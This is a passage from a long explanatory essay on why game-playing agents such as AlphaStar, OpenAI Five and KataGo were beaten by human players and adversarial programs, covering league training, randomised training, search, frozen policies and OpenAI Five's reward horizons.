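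*N* is the number of versions in the pool. If the past version won, its score stayed the same.

Dividing by *p*ᵢ stops a version's score from falling faster just because the system draws it more often. If the current agent beats version *i* with probability *w*ᵢ, that version's score falls on average by *p*ᵢ × *w*ᵢ × 0.01 / (*N* *p*ᵢ) = 0.01*w*ᵢ / *N* per game against a past version, so scores fall at different rates only when win rates differ. If two versions start with equal scores and the agent beats one 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, then after an average of 250 games per version in the pool, the harder one is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn.

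Like AlphaStar's weighting, this rule favours difficult opponents, but all of OpenAI Five's opponents were versions of itself. Each version was trained to play the whole game well, whereas AlphaStar's exploiters could use a strategy that was terrible overall if it exposed a single flaw. If no version of OpenAI Five had ever split up its heroes to attack several lanes, the agent would get no practice against that tactic, however the system chose its opponents.

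### Randomised heroes, items and starting conditions

OpenAI partly made up for this by varying the game. In training, heroes started with different amounts of gold and experience and with altered speed, armour and other attributes. The system drew teams at random from the hero pool and swapped, added or removed some of the items each hero was scripted to buy. It also sometimes weakened Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, so the agents could discover that killing it was worthwhile.

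OpenAI Five's randomised training came from the earlier one-on-one bot. According to OpenAI, the first version of that bot, in March 2017, beat scripted bots but got confused against humans. It began to beat humans after OpenAI randomised the units' health, speed and starting level in training. When a test player later beat the bot consistently, OpenAI increased the randomisation, and the player started to lose.

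The test player's results are the most direct evidence from either project that a change in training removed a weakness a person was exploiting. OpenAI did not have to work out what the player was doing and add it to the training. However, OpenAI doesn't say how many games the player lost afterwards or whether he had time to look for a new method. Randomisation changes the situations an agent faces but not how its opponent makes decisions, so it is unlikely to produce an opponent that leads dozens of creeps around the map, as visitors did to beat the one-on-one bot that August.

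Randomizing items had the same limit. Berner and colleagues point out that a team with randomly altered items is likely to be weaker than one with the carefully chosen standard set. OpenAI Five therefore often encountered unusual purchases without facing a team that had planned around them.

During development, all five heroes tended to group in a single lane and fight whoever came towards them, which gave up the resources in the other lanes. This habit later mattered in the Arena. To discourage it, OpenAI assigned each hero to a random set of lanes at the start of training games and penalised the hero for leaving them before a randomly chosen time. Berner and colleagues later compared early training with and without this rule and found little benefit.

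That comparison probably could not have shown whether the rule helped against split-pushing. OpenAI measured progress with games against 83 reference agents, most of them from OpenAI Five's own training history. Opponents that also tended to group together would rarely have exploited the agent's grouping. The team that won ten Arena games in a row exploited it by attacking several lanes and avoiding fights.

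### Rerun

After the Arena, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch. During the ten months of training OpenAI Five, the company had repeatedly changed the game version, the network and the training rules, each time transferring what the agent had learned. Rerun used the final settings from the beginning. With about 20 percent of the computing power used to train OpenAI Five, it reached a win rate of over 98 percent against that agent's final version.

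Given Rerun's win rate, a best response to OpenAI Five would win at least 98 percent of its games, although the public had won only 0.6 percent. But Rerun's wins are not good evidence of an exploit, because it learned the whole game by self-play and may simply have been a much better player.

OpenAI stopped training Rerun at that point, although it was still improving, and never let the public play it, so we don't know whether people could have beaten it with the methods from the Arena. Rerun had the same training approach as OpenAI Five and may have had some of the same blind spots. It beat OpenAI Five almost every time, but it could have done so by winning the early group fights, without ever learning to deal with five people who refused to fight.

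### Why trained opponents are an imperfect substitute for people

AlphaStar's exploiters searched for weaknesses by starting with human strategies, making small changes and keeping the ones that won more often. This works well if a partly correct version of a strategy already wins some games, but not if every step has to be right before the strategy wins. A human player can instead read the rules, watch a replay, guess what the agent handles badly and try an entire plan in the next game.

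Human players also had an easier target than AlphaStar's exploiters did, because the policies they faced on the ladder and in the Arena were frozen. AlphaStar's main agent kept learning while the exploiters trained against it, so a flaw could disappear before an exploiter had learned to use it well. The Go program KataGo was also frozen when another program learned to beat it.

Recent experiments with frozen policies give mixed results for league training. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studied agents that share resources and have to discourage a free-rider. A group with no protection scored 6 on the paper's measure of exploitability. Training against one fixed adversary reduced the score to 1.90–2.24, and training against a league of learned exploiters reduced it to 1.20–1.51.

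*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran a test of this kind in a different two-sided task. It froze each policy and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The exploiter succeeded 96 percent of the time on one side and 91 percent on the other against a policy trained with an ordinary single-agent method, and 94 percent of the time on both sides against a league-trained policy. *Reinforcement Learning* compares several methods and concludes that two-player training, including leagues, can help make policies more robust. But the gap between these two policies was small, and both remained highly exploitable.

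These tasks are very different from StarCraft, so we can't infer from either result how exploitable AlphaStar was. Together, the results show that league training does not guarantee robustness. Robustness depends on the opponents in the league and how long an attacker can train.

Researchers still use plain self-play when their main aim is strength. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates whether an agent for an online strategy game can reach the top level by training only against its current version. In DeepMind's experiments, that method produced a strong agent that lost to earlier versions of itself. A high win rate in Generals.io would not show whether the agent has the same problem.

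AlphaStar's method of favouring difficult opponents is also still in use. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) combines it with training against scripted programs, and tests the agent on six scripted opponents it did not face in training. This test can reveal overfitting to the training opponents, but it doesn't show how the agent would perform against an opponent who studies it and changes plans.

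### Later StarCraft agents and their human opponents

Tencent made the first detailed attempt to reproduce AlphaStar with less computing power. *TStarBot-X* describes a small version of the league with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all playing Zerg. This league generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used very few kinds of unit. The exploiters didn't explore enough to force the main agent to learn anything else.

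Tencent then started its exploiters from agents that imitated different human strategies, and used hand-written rules to teach the main agent which units counter which. The improved agent beat two Master players 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1. These are good results, but the Grandmasters played only seven and five games. An agent with a 65 percent chance of winning each game would still win seven in a row about one time in 20.

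SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, says that its agent DI-star reached parity with top professionals after five weeks of training. Zhou Hang, an eight-time Chinese StarCraft II champion who works for the company, made a similar assessment. Parity in a public demonstration is evidence of strength, but it is little indication of how the agent would do against someone who had studied it.

Huang and colleagues ran a much more useful test with ROA-Star, the agent from their improved league. They changed AlphaStar's method in two ways. First, they gave most exploiters a specific human strategy to work on. Some started from the main agent and refined its best strategies, while others practised strategies it had neglected. Second, they trained a separate network to predict what the opponent was hiding in the fog, and rewarded the agent for scouting that made the prediction more accurate.

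The new exploiters and the prediction network both helped against other agents. After five days of training, the copy of AlphaStar was tested against several main agents and won 6 percent of games against the one it did worst against. This lowest win rate rose to 21 percent with the new exploiters, 19 percent with the prediction network, and 50 percent with both. In the larger test, after ten days of training, the lowest win rate was 1 percent for the copy and 44 percent for ROA-Star.

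Huang and colleagues then invited three professional Protoss players, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world at that race, to play 20 games each against the fully trained agent. The players knew they were playing the agent, and the researchers encouraged them to look for its weaknesses in different ways. Each played ten games, waited a week and played ten more, with time to watch replays during the breaks. Two chose to be paid 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss, and the third chose a flat 100 yuan a game.

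ROA-Star drew 10–10 with Jieshi and MacSed and beat Cyan 12–8. It was ahead of all three at the start, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Huang and colleagues say it won a best-of-five against each player. If they mean the first five games, it won at least three of them, and at most seven of the remaining 15 against Jieshi and against MacSed.

People gradually learning to beat a frozen policy would produce this pattern, but so could a few lucky games at the start. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could beat the agent continuously. That is a reasonable conclusion from 20 games, but a player who found one near the end would have had little time to show it.

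ROA-Star also played herO, then the second-ranked Protoss professional, in two best-of-three matches. It won the first 2–0 and lost the second 2–1. Five games are too few to tell whether herO learned something between the matches. The 60 games against the other three players are much better evidence. They suggest that improved league training can produce an agent that stays competitive while professionals look for its weaknesses, even if its early advantage doesn't last.

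## Whether the lack of search explains the losses

A frozen policy tends to repeat its mistakes. Search gives a program a chance to catch them by simulating a move and the opponent's possible replies, then choosing a different move. On this view, MaNa could keep drawing the AlphaStar prototype's army home because the program never simulated what he would do once the army arrived.

If the lack of search explains the losses, a given network should become harder to exploit as it searches more. Researchers have tested this in Go, and search did help, but much less than we might expect from this explanation.

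### How search can overturn a bad move

Most strong Go programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which relies on a network with two outputs, a policy that suggests moves and a value that estimates the chance of winning. David Wu, who created the Go program KataGo, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that such a program plays out the moves its network suggests, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and continues from there. Each pass through the growing tree of positions is called a visit.

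Here is an illustration with invented numbers. In a turn-based strategy game, our army is halfway to the enemy base when two enemy units land behind our workers. We can bring the whole army home (move A) or send back a few units while the rest continue (move B). The policy gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, so an agent without search would usually choose A.

On each visit, the search tries the move with the higher score:

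score = *Q* + ½ × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the move's average winning chance in the search so far, or 0.5 if the move is untried. *P* is the policy's probability for the move, and *n* is how many times the search has tried it. *N* is the number of visits to the current position, counting its initial evaluation as one. The search therefore starts with the policy's most probable move, but shifts to other moves if the results are bad.

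| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried | Network's estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.65 | A | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.71 | A | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.76 | B | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.70 | B | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.66 | A | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.67 | B | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.65 | B | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.63 | B | 0.55 |

At first the network rates move A highly because the army easily outnumbers the raiders. On the second visit, the search tries the enemy's reply, flying away before the army arrives, and the estimate for A falls to 20 percent. The search then mostly tries B, and after eight visits it has tried B five times and A three times. Programs of this kind usually play the move with the most visits, so this one plays B.

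The search succeeds only because the network gives the bad position a low value once the search reaches it. Suppose the network still put our chance of winning at 65 percent after the raiders escaped, and in every later position on that line. The search would then try A seven times and B once, and the army would go home, which is the move the policy rated highest.

### Why neither agent searched during the game

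Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar's approach "sidesteps the difficulties of search-based methods due to imperfect models". A search has to simulate moves in a model of the game, and errors in that model can make a bad move look good. The game program itself would be an accurate model, but using it during a match raises several problems.

Speed is one obstacle to using search in Dota 2. OpenAI Five made a decision every 0.133 seconds. To follow 100 possible lines of play for 30 seconds each, it would have had to simulate 3,000 seconds of the game in that time, which means running it about 22,500 times faster than normal. Even if 100 machines shared the work, each would have to run the game about 225 times faster than normal. During training, according to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI ran its games at about half normal speed because this let it run slightly more than twice as many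 in parallel. A single game could have run faster, but probably not fast enough for this kind of search.

StarCraft II and Dota 2 also have far more possible actions than chess or Go. Berner and colleagues give an average of about 35 legal moves for chess and 250 for Go, while AlphaStar has 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. For OpenAI Five, even 8,000 actions per hero make more than 10¹⁹ combinations for a team of five. A search can skip actions to which the policy gives a low probability, as Go programs do, but it will then miss a good action that the policy wrongly rates as unlikely. A Dota 2 game also involves around 20,000 decisions, compared with 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go.

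Hidden information makes a search difficult even to start. To simulate the next minute, the program would need a complete position, including whatever the opponent has built in the fog, so it would have to generate many possible positions and estimate how likely each one was. To make training more stable, DeepMind gave AlphaStar's value function the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own. This did no harm because the agent did not use the value function during play, but a search would have needed a version that worked without the opponent's observations.

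These obstacles are less serious if the program searches over broad plans instead of individual actions. For example, every few seconds it could compare sending all its units home with sending only a few. Vinyals and colleagues note that many earlier programs for the original StarCraft combined hand-written rules with techniques such as search. None of them had beaten a professional, or even a strong casual player. Search was therefore not enough to make a strong StarCraft program, but it might still have helped one that was already as strong as AlphaStar.

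OpenAI used search only in the draft, where the obstacles to it are absent. Both teams' picks are visible, there are few choices, and nobody needs to decide in a fraction of a second. OpenAI wrote its first drafting program, for its August 2018 matches, in only a week. The company was evidently willing to use search when it was practical.

### How poker programs search with hidden cards

Poker programs handle hidden information by tracking beliefs, meaning the probability of each hand the opponent might hold. Suppose an opponent has a strong hand 25 percent of the time and always bets with it, but also bets with a third of their weak hands. They bet with a strong hand 25 percent of the time and bluff another 25 percent, so after a bet, the chance that they have a strong hand is one half.

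This calculation depends on knowing how the opponent plays. If a program searched on the false assumption that its opponent never bluffed, it would treat every bet as a sign of a strong hand and keep folding, however much it searched. The opponent could then win by bluffing with every hand. Search under hidden information can therefore add a new way to be exploited.

The method works well in poker because there are few enough possible hands to track. In the two-player game with two private cards each, an opponent can have only 1,225 different hands once a player has seen their own. Timbers and colleagues take the same approach in their program for finding best responses. It calculates the exact probability of each hidden hand from the opponent's policy, draws a hand from those probabilities, and runs a simulation with it. They acknowledge that this works only when there are few enough possibilities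 to list in full. StarCraft has too many to list, because the unknowns include the position of every unit in the fog and everything the opponent has built or started building.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how Libratus, a poker program that searched during play, beat champion players in 2017, partly with very large bets that were not then a normal part of top-level poker. Search can therefore work in games with hidden information. But Libratus's success does not show that search alone prevents exploitation, because its designers also used methods meant to approach perfect play. According to Timbers and colleagues, both Libratus and DeepStack, another program that beat professionals, are theoretically guaranteed to approach perfect play.

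### What search did for a Go program under attack

Go allows a much better test because researchers can leave the network unchanged and vary only how much it searches. Both players see the whole board, take turns placing stones, capture groups by surrounding them, and compete for territory.

Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. The attackers learned an effective exploit in Go however much the victim searched, but took significantly longer to find one when the victim searched more. Wang and colleagues report that, in a later version of the study, the attackers won 90 percent of games against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent when it used 800 visits per move.

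The exploit shows how search can fail. The attacker filled almost the whole board and got AlphaZero to pass, which ended the game in a position the computer scored as a loss for AlphaZero. The network evaluated passing as a certain win. In one case, a long enough search lowered the estimated chance of winning to 23 percent, but by then passing had accumulated so many visits that the program chose it anyway. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and given AlphaZero the win, so this exploit depended on computer scoring rules.

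In chess, the attackers beat an AlphaZero agent from early in training but not later versions. Those later versions were not great players, since even with search the agent could not beat the stronger settings of the chess program Stockfish. Timbers and colleagues think the attackers never won often enough to start learning. AlphaStar's exploiters may have had the same problem.

Wang and colleagues ran a more demanding test on KataGo. Their first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, also by tricking it into passing too early. They then added a rule that prevented this trick and trained a second attacker, which learned to make KataGo build a ring of connected stones around one of the attacker's groups and then captured the whole ring. This table gives the second attacker's results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, with the anti-passing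 rule switched off.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker won | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The overall decline is too large to be chance, though the difference between the last two rows could be. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won most of its games against a version that needed more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

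Search improved KataGo's ordinary play far more efficiently than its resistance to attack. Wang and colleagues estimate that, without search, the network was about as strong as a top-100 European player. A follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), estimates that 64 visits per move were enough to make it superhuman. Even with ten million visits, it remained vulnerable to an attacker that loses to amateurs.

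The reason is that the network misjudges positions with rings of stones. For most of a losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often did not fall until one move before it lost the ring. When it simulated the attack, it usually stopped at a position that the network also misjudged, as in the second version of the illustration above. Search helped only when it went far enough ahead to reach positions that the network judged correctly.

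### How far ahead KataGo had to look

To test whether search improved KataGo's judgement, a Go expert on Wang's team chose ten positions from games it had lost. Each position was its last chance to win. KataGo had made a mistake in all ten when its search was limited to 1,600 visits. The team then had it search for longer.

| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
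| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

This is good evidence, although the sample is small and the zero in the first row is by design. It also avoids a problem with the win rates. The attacker planned its moves as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions became less accurate as KataGo searched more. Some of the decline in its win rate may therefore be due to the attacker's worse predictions rather than to KataGo becoming more robust. In a test with an earlier attacker, Wang and colleagues replaced this assumption with an exact simulation of KataGo's search, and the attacker won all of its games.

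The attacker also adapted to search. Wang and colleagues compared 25 of its wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 wins by a more fully trained attacker against KataGo at 10 million visits. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in the first group and 8.4 moves before it in the second, so the more fully trained attacker was setting up captures further in advance. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

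One of the researchers used the attack without a computer's help and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won when the bot started with nine extra stones, an enormous advantage, and beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. KataGo could simulate thousands of continuations before every move and still lose repeatedly to the same attack, so a program that searches can also repeat mistakes if its search cannot detect them.

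### Attacks on better-defended programs

Since December 2022, KataGo's training has included some games that start with the attack already under way. The new networks did well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against these networks and two other defended programs. One of the two had gone through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the defender learned to stop it. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can connect distant parts of the board directly.

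All three defences failed against new attackers. One figure in the table, the 27 percent, comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defended program | Attacker's wins with less search by the defender | Attacker's wins with more search by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | – | 56% at 65,536 visits |
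| Nine rounds of defence, first attacker | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of defence, second attacker | – | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% at 65,536 visits |

When the program with nine rounds of defence used eight times as many search visits, it almost completely stopped an attacker that had used less than 5 percent as much computing power as the program's own training. Another attacker, which had used 26 percent as much, won 42 percent of its games even when the program increased its visits another 16-fold. Search can stop a particular attack, but someone with more time or computing power may find another that works.

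More search does increase the computing power needed for an attack. When Tseng and colleagues increased the defender's search from 256 to 1,024 visits, the first attacker needed slightly more than four times as much to succeed. Most of the increase came from playing training games against a slower opponent. A human attacker needs almost none of this computation, because a person can learn the method from published games.

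Tseng and colleagues also found a very different exploit, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The exploit won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but was less effective than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that the network overlooks a sequence of only two or three moves, so search corrects the error more easily. Rings of stones are harder to handle because they have a vast number of variations, few of which appear in training.

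The weakness remains. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites attacks on KataGo as an example of such agents' flaws, and notes that another strong program, ELF OpenGo, often mishandled ladders, long forced sequences that beginners learn to read. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now evaluates most ring positions correctly, thanks to examples added by hand, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved".

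### Would search have helped AlphaStar and OpenAI Five?

Nobody has measured how exploitable either agent was with and without search, so the evidence has to come from other games. The Go experiments suggest that search helps most when the opponent punishes a mistake quickly and the network's evaluation then reflects the damage.

The raids on AlphaStar took much longer to play out than KataGo's two-stone mistake. If the army needed 30 seconds to go home and find the raiders gone, AlphaStar would have made about 80 decisions in that time at its average pace, and OpenAI Five would have made 225. A search that went one decision at a time would have had to look far deeper than the eight or so moves that defeated KataGo at 10 million visits. A search over broad plans might have covered the same period in two or three steps, but only if the opponents it simulated included one who would pick up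 his units and leave.

We also can't compare the agents' records directly, because their human opponents had different help. KataGo, which searched, lost 14 of 15 games to one person, while OpenAI Five, which did not, lost fewer than 1 percent of its public games. But the person who beat KataGo had learned from an attacking program that had trained for the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single graphics processor, with unlimited access to KataGo's network. Nobody trained a comparable program to exploit OpenAI Five and then made its games public, so the difference in records is not evidence that search makes programs easier to exploit.

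KataGo's history shows how much the time spent looking for weaknesses matters. Go players had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before their attacker found it. If people had had only a few days to look, as the players in OpenAI's Arena did, KataGo would have seemed very robust.

Search also affects how a program learns. KataGo plays its training games with search, and its network learns to predict the moves the search chose. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program from DeepMind, also used search in training. A KataGo network playing without search therefore still benefits from millions of past searches, whereas AlphaStar and OpenAI Five learned without any. The Go experiments removed search only from play, so they do not measure the effect of never having had it, which could be larger.

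A policy that doesn't search can still be almost impossible to exploit. A trivial example is choosing rock, paper or scissors with equal probability. For a better example, Timbers and colleagues compared two policies in Leduc poker, a very small version of poker. Neither policy searched during play. The policy from CFR+, an algorithm designed to approach perfect play, had an exploitability of about 0.00001. The policy from A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, had losses to a best response of 4.78, added over both seats. That was slightly worse than the 4.74 for a player who acted at random.

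A2C belongs to the same family of methods that DeepMind and OpenAI used, although both companies added much to make their agents more robust. The comparison shows that the way a policy is trained can matter a great deal even without search. CFR+ is not practical for StarCraft, but Tseng and colleagues suggest that related approaches might make Go programs more robust. One of their examples is DeepNash, which approximates perfect play in Stratego, a much larger board game with hidden pieces. DeepNash also learned without a model to search in.

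Researchers could test this explanation directly by giving a frozen copy of AlphaStar or OpenAI Five increasing amounts of search. They would have to train new attackers at each level of search, because attackers trained against the version without search would make the other versions look harder to beat than they were. They would also have to check, as Wang and colleagues did, that the attackers were not winning simply because they were better players.

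A Go network is easier to exploit when it plays without search than when it searches, so it is plausible that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were easier to exploit than they would have been with a good search. The evidence so far does not show that search would have prevented their losses.

Search would probably have helped with some mistakes more than others. When OpenAI Five was slow to defend its ancient, even a short simulation might have reached the point where the building fell and the game ended, so the search would not have needed a good value estimate. Search would probably have helped less against split-pushing, because each tower lost in an empty lane does only a little damage and the game may last another half an hour. To detect the danger, a search would have to rely on the network's value estimates for positions that OpenAI Five may rarely have met in training.

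## Explanations that do not depend on search

The people who beat AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had advantages unrelated to looking ahead. They learned from one game to the next while the policies stayed the same, and they could lead a game into situations that were rare in the agents' training. OpenAI Five's reward and its hand-written rules may also have distorted its play. Some winners may just have been better players or gotten lucky. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different patterns of wins.

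### People learned while the policies stayed the same

Both agents could adapt a little within a single game because their LSTM memory changed at every step. However, their frozen weights determined what the memory recorded and how it affected the next action, so the agents could only respond in ways they had learned in training. An agent that has never trained against repeated raids is unlikely to start leaving guards at home in the middle of a match. The memory also doesn't last beyond the game. Vinyals and colleagues define AlphaStar's input as everything it has observed and done since the start of the current game.

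OpenAI Five's training was poorly suited to teaching the network to remember things for long. According to Berner and colleagues, it adjusted the network using samples of 16 consecutive decisions, which cover about two seconds. Information could stay in the network's internal state for much longer, and the network could learn to use it, but no single sample covered both storing information and using it a minute later. OpenAI built in some memory by hand. For example, when an enemy hero disappeared into the fog, the network continued to receive its last observation of that hero.

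An agent with frozen weights can still adapt between games if its memory carries over from one game to the next. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that receives a history of earlier hands as well as the current one. It trains partly against deliberately flawed players, so training rewards it for using that history. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had no equivalent memory of earlier games, while their human opponents could remember those games and watch the replays.

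Here is an invented example of how much this can matter. A team wins 10 percent of its games against a fixed agent until it discovers a flaw, and 70 percent afterwards. It has a one in ten chance of discovering the flaw in each game. Its chance of winning game *n* is then

0.7 − 0.6 × 0.9^(*n* − 1)

The last column of the table assumes that five such teams play at the same time and share their findings after each game.

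| Game | Team working alone | Team sharing with four others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 16% | 35% |
| 5 | 31% | 63% |
| 10 | 47% | 69% |
| 20 | 62% | 70% |
| 50 | 70% | 70% |

A team that works alone and stops after two games wins 13 percent of them on average, even though the agent has a flaw that would eventually let the team win 70 percent. If the developers fixed the flaw as soon as somebody found it, the team's win rate would stay near 10 percent until it found another flaw.

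If human learning explains the wins, players' win rates should rise with practice, rise faster when players share what they find, and fall when the agent changes. The best evidence that practice helps comes from ROA-Star, a later StarCraft agent whose win rate fell as three professionals each played 20 games against it. Human wins in OpenAI's Arena also came slowly at first, but that could have been chance, or stronger teams may have joined later.

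Few people played OpenAI Five long enough to get far along such a learning curve. GamesBeat reports that players spent an average of two and a half hours against it, enough for three or four full-length games. One person spent almost 30 hours, enough for about 40 games. N0tail, of the professional team OG, thought his team would need to play about 50 before it could win reliably.

The third prediction has less support. The evidence is one test player, who had been beating OpenAI's one-on-one bot but began to lose after the company changed how it trained the bot.

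A recent result from another game suggests a limit to how much practice helps human players. In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid under fog of war and try to capture each other's base, with a turn every half second. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports that an agent acting directly from its policy spent two months on the public ladder, won 82.5 percent of its 1,147 rated games and was first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The first of them played 256 games against it, far more than any professional played against AlphaStar or OpenAI Five, and still won only 26 percent. The total doesn't show whether that player improved, since most of the 67 wins could have come near the end. But if the policy stayed the same throughout, this is good evidence that a strong player can practise extensively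 against a frozen policy without learning to beat it reliably.

Freezing a policy lets people exploit the same flaw repeatedly, but it does not explain why the flaw exists. A policy that played perfectly could stay frozen forever without anyone learning to exploit it.

### Situations that training never reached

Reinforcement learning improves a policy in the situations that occur during training. In other situations, the policy still outputs an action, but how good that action is depends on how well the policy generalises from its training. When an agent trains mostly against itself, those training situations are mainly ones that it and its copies create.

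Some situations are also very hard to reach by chance. Suppose a position comes up only after ten particular choices, and an untrained agent makes each with probability ¼. It will reach the position about once in 4¹⁰ games (roughly a million). If training starts some games from that position, the agent can practise it immediately.

*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea directly. The researchers took small games such as Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, and replaced each decision with a walk across a grid to a square that stood for the chosen action. This made the games long and hard to explore, but a learned policy could still be converted back to the small game and its exploitability calculated exactly. Some agents started part of their training games from positions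 in previously recorded play. With the same amount of computation, they became less exploitable than agents that started every game from the beginning.

This is strong evidence that the situations an agent practises affect its exploitability, because neither kind of agent searched and the researchers measured exploitability instead of inferring it from wins. But the recorded positions were synthetic and the games were tiny. The method can also introduce errors when information is hidden. For example, if the recorded poker positions contain too many bluffs, the agent may learn to call too often. Lanier and colleagues reduced this problem by telling the agent which kind of start each game had.

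AlphaStar learned to imitate the moves in human games, but DeepMind did not describe starting its training games from the middle of human ones. Imitation teaches an agent what people do in a position, but gives it no practice recovering from mistakes that people seldom make.

Research on self-driving cars has found similar failures. *CounterPlay* (2026) studies a driving policy that had persistent problems with giving way and getting stuck, even after 100 billion steps of self-play. Another billion steps of the same training barely helped. The new method went back from a failure to an earlier moment, looked for a driving style that would have avoided it, and taught this to the policy. On a set of difficult interactions, the policy trained this way scored an average of 7.9 points higher than one given further ordinary training. The gain was 10.0 points in recorded human traffic but only 5.7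 among cautious versions of the policy. We would expect this pattern if the original policy had trouble with unfamiliar drivers.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) gives a similar explanation for its policies' collisions. The policies trained on scenes from nine-second recordings in which cars seldom interacted, so they only occasionally practised difficult coordination. The paper calls this a likely reason but does not test it separately.

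The fighting game studied in *Reinforcement Learning* is a closer comparison. The trained agents defended themselves when a human attacked, but people could beat them "rather consistently" by staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moments. As with creep pulling against OpenAI's one-on-one bot, a simple method beat an agent that handled ordinary attacks well.

Players suspected early on that OpenAI Five had this kind of weakness. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, published after its August 2018 match, quotes the view that nobody could beat the system mechanically and that a team would have to use fog, items and skills in unexpected ways.

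The explanation fits creep pulling very well, because the copies the bot trained against presumably never did it, and it probably also fits the ten-win team's refusal to fight. It does not fit the game that OpenAI Five lost after an audience chose its heroes badly. The system had often played random line-ups in training, and its very low estimate of its chance of winning before that game suggests that it evaluated the situation correctly and was already in a losing position.

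Practice does not always remove a weakness. Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five had trouble with the geometry of Fissure, a spell cast by the hero Earthshaker, although training regularly included that hero. AlphaStar's losses to cannon rushes and warp prisms may or may not be another example. The human games it imitated almost certainly included these standard tactics, but its own clumsy responses may have led to positions that were new to it.

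StarCraft has so many possible positions that almost every one is new in some detail, which makes it too easy to blame any loss on unfamiliarity. A proper test would be to add the suspected situations to training and check whether the weakness disappears.

### Rewards, horizons and hand-written rules

OpenAI Five learned to maximise rewards that counted for less the later they came. A reward *k* decisions in the future had a weight of γ^*k*, where γ is slightly below 1. Berner and colleagues summarise how far ahead this looks with a horizon:

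*H* = *T* / (1 − γ)

*T* is the game time per decision, 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon is 0.133 / 0.0007 = 190 seconds. The paper gives 180 seconds for this setting because 0.9993 is rounded. A reward one horizon away has about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one.

OpenAI raised the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds over the project. The table gives the weight of a delayed reward at three horizons.

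| Reward arrives after | 60-second horizon | 190-second horizon | 840-second horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 37% | 73% | 93% |
| 5 minutes | 0.7% | 21% | 70% |
| 10 minutes | under 0.01% | 4% | 49% |

A short horizon favours immediate gains from a fight over a stronger economy ten minutes later. This could help explain why early versions looked for group fights and lost slowly when opponents avoided those fights.

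To test the effect of the horizon, OpenAI continued training an agent from a 180-second horizon with different settings. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the original agent, though with shrinking gains, up to the longest tried, 6 to 12 minutes. The experiment did not measure whether longer horizons made the agent harder for people to exploit. The version in the Arena had probably reached the 840-second setting, and a team still beat it ten times by avoiding fights.

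The rewards were mostly for intermediate achievements. Each hero earned 5 points for winning, 6 for destroying a barracks, and between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, depending on the tower. Heroes also received points for gold and experience, and lost a point for dying. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40 percent for every ten minutes of play. Berner and colleagues think these rewards probably influenced the system's playing style.

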